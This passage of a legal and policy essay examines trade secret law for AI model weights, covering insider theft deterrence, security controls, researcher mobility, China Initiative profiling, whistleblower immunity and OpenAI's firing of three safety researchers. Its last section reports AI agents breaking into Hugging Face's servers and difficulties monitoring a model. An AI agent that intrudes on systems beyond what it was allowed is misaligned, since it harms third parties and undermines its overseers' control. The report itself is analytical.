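About two weeks before the FBI arrested Zhang at San Jose airport in July 2018, agents searched the home of another Apple engineer, Weibao Wang. He flew to Guangzhou that night. Prosecutors announced charges against him in 2023, but the United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a US court is unlikely to try him unless he leaves China.

Engineer C, who passes weights to a company backed by a foreign state, could plan for this from the start. The state might offer C a home, a job and protection from extradition. C would give up living in the United States and have to be careful about travel. In 2018 Belgium extradited Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain aircraft engine secrets, to the United States, where a judge later sentenced him to 20 years. That risk would trouble someone who hopes to keep working in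 Silicon Valley far more than someone who already planned to go home.

So the threat of punishment works best on people with careers, property and families in the United States. Most of an AI developer's staff fit that description, but the people a foreign intelligence service would choose to recruit may not.

### Why companies are easier to deter

A company that buys stolen weights or hires the thief is often easier to deter than the thief. A legitimate AI company that wanted to use the weights would have to store them, run them and explain to its own engineers where they came from, and any of those engineers could report it. The company also has money and products that a court can reach.

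In the earlier example, a rival that stole a $500 million model might have saved about $177 million by not training its own a year later. If the court based damages on that saving and tripled them, the rival would pay about $530 million, so the theft would stop being profitable on average once the rival's chance of losing in court reached a third. If damages covered only the developer's lost profits and the rival's other profits, the tripled total would be $300 million, and the chance of losing would have to reach 59% to have the same effect. The appeals courts' disagreement about avoided costs therefore affects how well the law deters buyers, as well as how much victims recover. A rival that had built its main product on the stolen weights could fear an injunction more than either sum.

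Companies seem to respond to trade secret law. States adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times, and the economist Ivan Png used those differences to study its effects. In *Law and Innovation* (2017), he found that adoption was associated with more research spending by larger companies and by companies in high-tech industries, apparently because owners felt safer investing in secrets. But Png did not count thefts, so his study doesn't show whether the law made them rarer.

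Sanctions extend the threat of punishment to buyers abroad. On 24 February 2026 the State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act for the first time, against Sergey Zelenyuk, his Russian company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Operation Zero was the broker that had bought Williams's tools. *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-of-Its-Kind Sanctions*, by the law firm Steptoe, advised companies to review how they bring in new employees and work with partners abroad. Companies with American customers or investors have reason to take that advice, but sanctions may not deter a broker that openly advertises to the Russian government.

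### Copies that no court can recall

Punishment comes after the theft, so imprisoning the employee does not stop a foreign laboratory from running a copy it already has. A prison sentence may deter other employees, but the first theft may already have done most of the harm.

A single thief is also enough for a developer to lose control of its weights. Suppose 500 people can copy the weights, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 39%. If the threat of punishment halved each person's chance, that figure would fall to about 22%. If the developer instead cut the number of people with access from 500 to 50, it would fall to about 5%. These numbers are also only illustrative, but the difference may be a reason for a developer to limit access rather than rely on the threat of punishment.

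RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights described 38 ways of attacking a developer and five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. It recommended that developers keep weights on a small number of closely controlled systems, reduce the number of people with access and set up programs to detect insider threats.

Developers have since adopted some of these measures. In May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it used more than 100 security controls, including requiring a second person to approve access to weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. If only one gigabyte an hour could leave unnoticed, copying a 700-gigabyte file like DeepSeek V3's would take 29 days, which gives security staff time to act. But under its policy at the time, Anthropic did not promise protection against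 sophisticated insiders, a category that included employees who, like Engineer A, had access to the systems that process weights.

Security measures also make the law a better deterrent. Good logs raise the chance of detection, which Nagin found matters most, and give prosecutors the evidence they need. If two people must approve each copy, A has to deceive a colleague or recruit one, and a recruit might go to the FBI.

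The law can also weaken security. Mark Lemley, a law professor, argued in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (2008) that legal protection lets companies spend less on security. That saving is a benefit for a customer list, since the owner can sue and recover most of what it lost. It would not be worth the risk for model weights, because damages would not get them back. The law does require companies to take reasonable measures to protect their secrets, but a court could find a developer's precautions reasonable even if they would not stop a determined engineer.

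Developers have to rely more on the law to protect training methods, which are harder to confine than weights. Security can keep documents from leaving with Researcher B, but to protect what B remembers, the old employer has to hope that B will keep a promise or that the new employer is afraid of a lawsuit.

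## What strict enforcement costs: job changes, profiling and silence

A new employer that fears a lawsuit may keep Researcher B from repeating an unpublished training method. It may also decide that hiring B isn't worth the risk, even if B intends to keep every promise. Strict enforcement can therefore harm people who have taken nothing, and some of that harm spreads to the wider field.

### Job changes and the spread of ideas

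In the 1970s the electronics companies along Route 128, near Boston, rivaled those of Silicon Valley, but by the 1990s they had fallen well behind. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, offered a legal explanation in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not, so engineers in California could take their experience to competitors or start their own companies. Each employer would have preferred to keep its staff, but all gained from hiring people who had learned elsewhere.

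Gilson thought trade secret law did less to stop this exchange, because suits were expensive and the use of a secret was hard to prove. If he was right, making those suits easier to win could bring back some of the restrictions that California avoided by banning non-competes.

Comparing two regions can't settle the question because they differ in too many ways. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer used a monthly national survey to follow college-educated men in the computer industry. Those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40% more often than the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California also changed employers often, which fits Gilson's theory. But the researchers found no such pattern in California's other industries, where the same ban applies, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

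Changes in a state's law give better evidence. Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, as part of an antitrust reform. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to compare inventors' job moves before and after the repeal. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) reports that mobility fell by about 8% relative to states that still refused to enforce non-competes. It fell more for inventors in narrow technical fields, who probably resemble AI researchers most. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found in *Locked In?* (2022) that mobility there rose by 11% and new hires' pay by 4%.

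The inevitable disclosure doctrine is closer to trade secret enforcement, since it can bar people from a new job because of what they know. In *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (2018), Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay compared inventors in states whose courts adopted the doctrine with inventors elsewhere. They found that adoption hurt innovation as measured by patents. Some of the decline came from inventions that companies still made but kept secret instead of patenting. For the rest, their results are consistent with inventors having less reason to impress other employers when they can't easily leave. They didn't find that reduced mobility itself explained it.

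People may also obey restrictions that no court would enforce. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara analyzed a survey of 11,505 workers in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020). Non-competes were associated with fewer moves to competitors even in states that do not enforce them. Similarly, a stern letter about trade secrets could discourage a move by an engineer who has copied nothing but can't afford a lawyer. OpenAI raised a similar concern when it accused xAI of trying to "bully" former employees.

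The main reply is that weak protection also does harm. A company that can't rely on the law may tell each employee less, so ideas spread more slowly inside the company even if they spread faster outside it. *Consider This* (Starr, 2019) offers some support for this. It found that workers in a state with average enforcement of non-competes received about 14% more training than workers in a state with no enforcement, though they earned about 4% less.

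AI developers already restrict what their staff can discuss. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI employees working on its o1 model had to check that colleagues were in the same "tent" before talking about the project in shared offices. Stronger trade secret law might let a developer relax such rules for training methods, but probably not for model weights, because a lawsuit can't undo the copying of a file.

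The objection also applies much more to lawsuits over what employees remember than to cases about copied files. Punishing Engineer A for uploading a weights file hardly interferes with lawful job changes, since nobody needs the old employer's weights to start a new job. Suing people like Researcher B over what they remember interferes considerably, particularly if the employer never has to say exactly what the secret is. A government that wants more enforcement can concentrate on copied files and lose little of what Gilson valued.

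### The China Initiative

Enforcement can also fall more heavily on some people than others. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to pursue trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage that benefited China. Under the initiative, prosecutors came to accuse many academics of hiding Chinese affiliations or funding, usually without alleging that they had stolen anything.

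In December 2021, MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases brought under the Justice Department's China Initiative. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, which doesn't prove bias by itself, since a program aimed at China will naturally lead to charges against people with connections to China. But only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. That is harder to defend, because the department had presented the program largely as a response to spying and theft.

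Anming Hu, a nanotechnology professor at the University of Tennessee who was born in China and is a Canadian citizen, was the first academic to stand trial under the initiative. FBI agents followed him and his son for nearly two years and found no espionage. In 2020, prosecutors charged Hu with wire fraud and false statements, alleging that he had concealed his work with a university in Beijing while receiving NASA money. Federal law forbids NASA to spend research money on collaboration with China or Chinese universities.

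The jury could not agree on a verdict in June 2021. That September, Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on every count. He found no evidence that Hu had meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. Hu had lost his job by then, and the university later reinstated him.

Prosecutors can also misunderstand the technology. In 2015, before the initiative began, they charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, with sending China the design of a restricted device called a pocket heater. They dropped the case four months later, after experts explained that his emails described something else. An AI case could go wrong the same way if investigators mistook a published training method for a secret one.

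The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases, said he had seen no sign that prejudice had driven any decision. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. In 2024 the House passed a bill to revive the program, but it died in the Senate.

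Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. Even so, departures could hurt US AI research. According to the think tank MacroPolo, about 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China, slightly more than had them from the United States.

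### The government's case, and the limits of profiling

The government's concern about China has a solid basis. When it launched the initiative, the Justice Department said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of its trade secret cases had some connection to China. In 2020, FBI Director Christopher Wray said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours.

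Those figures count the cases investigators chose to pursue, so they can't show that the choices were fair. Convictions are better evidence, and they show that Chinese intelligence sometimes seeks out people with family or professional ties to China. For example, Yanjun Xu, the Chinese intelligence officer whom Belgium extradited in 2018, arranged for a Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk in Nanjing and later asked him for technical information.

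But the engineer then helped the FBI draw Xu to Belgium. An employee who expects to become a suspect has less reason to report such an approach.

Profiling employees of Chinese origin would also miss many thieves. Anthony Levandowski took his files to an American company, and Peter Williams, an Australian, sold hacking tools to a Russian broker. Suppose 500 people can copy a developer's weights and 190 of them are of Chinese origin. Assume, purely for the sake of argument, that each of the 190 has a 0.3% chance of stealing the weights in a given year and each of the others has a 0.1% chance. Watching only the 190 would miss about 35% of the expected thefts and put nearly 190 innocent people under suspicion. Logs that flag unusual downloads by anyone would cover all 500. Monitoring staff more closely because of their national origin could also violate federal employment discrimination law.

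### Race and nationality in Ding's case

Judge Vince Chhabria said at a hearing that he suspected prosecutors would not have charged Linwei Ding if the case had involved another country. But he did not find that they had acted unlawfully, and he indicated at the same hearing that he was unlikely to dismiss the espionage charges, as Law360 reported.

Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who claims selective prosecution must show that prosecutors did not prosecute people of another race in similar circumstances and that they meant to discriminate. He needs some evidence of this before he can demand the government's files, though the files may be the only place to find it. Chhabria's remark concerned a country, not a defendant's ethnicity, and prosecutors may lawfully give priority to thefts that benefit a particular rival government.

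The seven theft counts would be hard to call selective prosecution, since prosecutors had charged Levandowski with 33 counts for taking files from the same company. The espionage counts are more troubling. To prove them, prosecutors called a foreign policy expert to help show that AI is a major priority for the Chinese government, according to Law360. It is, but that applies equally to every engineer who starts an AI company in Shanghai and is little evidence of what any one of them intends. Ding faced those counts for 18 months before Chhabria acquitted him of them.

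Ding also argued that prosecutors had removed potential jurors of Chinese descent and then invented reasons for doing so. Each side in a federal trial can remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason, but *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) forbids prosecutors to do this because of race. If the defense raises a plausible objection, the prosecutor must offer a race-neutral explanation, and the judge decides whether it is genuine. Chhabria found the prosecutors' reasons credible and refused a new trial in June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026).

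Under *Batson*, the judge decides whether the prosecutor's stated reason for removing a juror is honest, so a weak reason can pass if the judge believes it. California's state courts must reject a removal if an objective observer would see a substantial likelihood that race played a part, whatever the lawyer intended. That stricter rule does not apply in federal court, where prosecutors bring economic espionage cases.

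### What employees may tell the government

Trade secret law and employment agreements can also discourage people from reporting danger. In a 2024 open letter, 13 people, including current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). A month later, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff*, 2024).

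Congress had anticipated part of this problem when it passed the DTSA. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), nobody is liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret if they do so:

- in confidence;
- to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer;
- solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

A person can also include a secret in a court filing if the filing is sealed from the public. Employees who sue over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case under similar conditions.

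Suppose a safety researcher suspects that a developer has lied to California about the results of its risk tests. The researcher can confidentially give the state attorney general the unpublished results, even if they reveal how the model works. The suspicion doesn't have to be correct.

The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety organizations, or disclosures about dangers that break no law. The second exclusion is a serious gap in a field with few specific rules. If the researcher thinks a lawful training method will produce a model nobody can control, section 1833(b) offers no clear protection for revealing the method, even to an official. California's SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation for reporting catastrophic dangers, but that is not the same as immunity from a trade secret suit.

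Section 1833(b) shields whistleblowers from trade secret liability but not from being fired. It also doesn't excuse breaking into a folder to get evidence. An employee it protects may still have to prove that in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents from it. He said he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing, but a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit at the outset because the facts that would support his immunity were not yet established.

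Any contract with an employee or contractor that governs confidential information must include notice of the immunity or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer that omits this can still sue, but cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees from that employee under the DTSA. In the earlier example of the $500 million model, this would reduce the developer's maximum claim against Engineer A from $300 million to $100 million. Few engineers could pay either sum, so the penalty gives employers little incentive to tell staff their rights.

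### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that the company had asked to examine the incident.

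OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about nearly everything that matters:

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | They repeatedly violated clear policies on sensitive information | OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers |
| Did they leak anything? | They mishandled information, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
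| Were their talks with METR the problem? | The firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | Korbak says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which was his job |

Wang gave a different reason for her dismissal, saying OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She had needed access to the inbox for work, and said she later asked the IT department to remove it, without success. According to the researchers' letter, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the three also denied telling a news outlet about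 problems with monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company found they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety organization that had also examined the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

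Disappearing messages fit both accounts, since people use them to hide the theft of secrets but also for gossip, for privacy or because they fear an employer's reaction to criticism. The messages might have shown which account was true, but they were designed to delete themselves. Even knowing the subject of the conversation may not be enough to tell. An engineer who wants to explain why a model is hard to monitor may have to describe how it reasons, and a competitor could find that description very useful.

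If one of the three did reveal a trade secret to an outside researcher without permission, good motives would not clearly prevent a civil claim, because the DTSA does not require an intent to profit. Section 1833(b) would probably not help either, since Greenblatt was not an official or, as far as is known, acting as anyone's lawyer. Because the section covers disclosures made "indirectly", it might protect a report that an outside organization passes to the government, but only if the employee meant it to get there and suspected a crime or other violation. Theft under section 1832 would be much harder to prove without evidence that the employee meant someone to profit.

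California law wouldn't necessarily protect their jobs. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the law generally covers disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He reserved judgment on whether the firings were justified.

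A good argument for Bullock's position is that if anyone could lawfully send secrets to any outsider who worked on safety, a thief could claim to be helping with safety too, and the outsider's laptop might be much easier to hack than the developer's servers. OpenAI's fear of leaks also had some basis. Eight days after it announced the dismissals, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan for allegedly bugging one of the company's conference rooms.

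But the narrow rule lets a company control which outsiders learn about its failures. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to say what the three had shared and with whom. Such a broad promise would leave the company unable to act against a real leak. A better promise would name the outside evaluators staff may contact, require those evaluators to keep the information secret, and specify in advance which technical details need approval. Employees could then report a safety concern without guessing whether the company would later call it theft.
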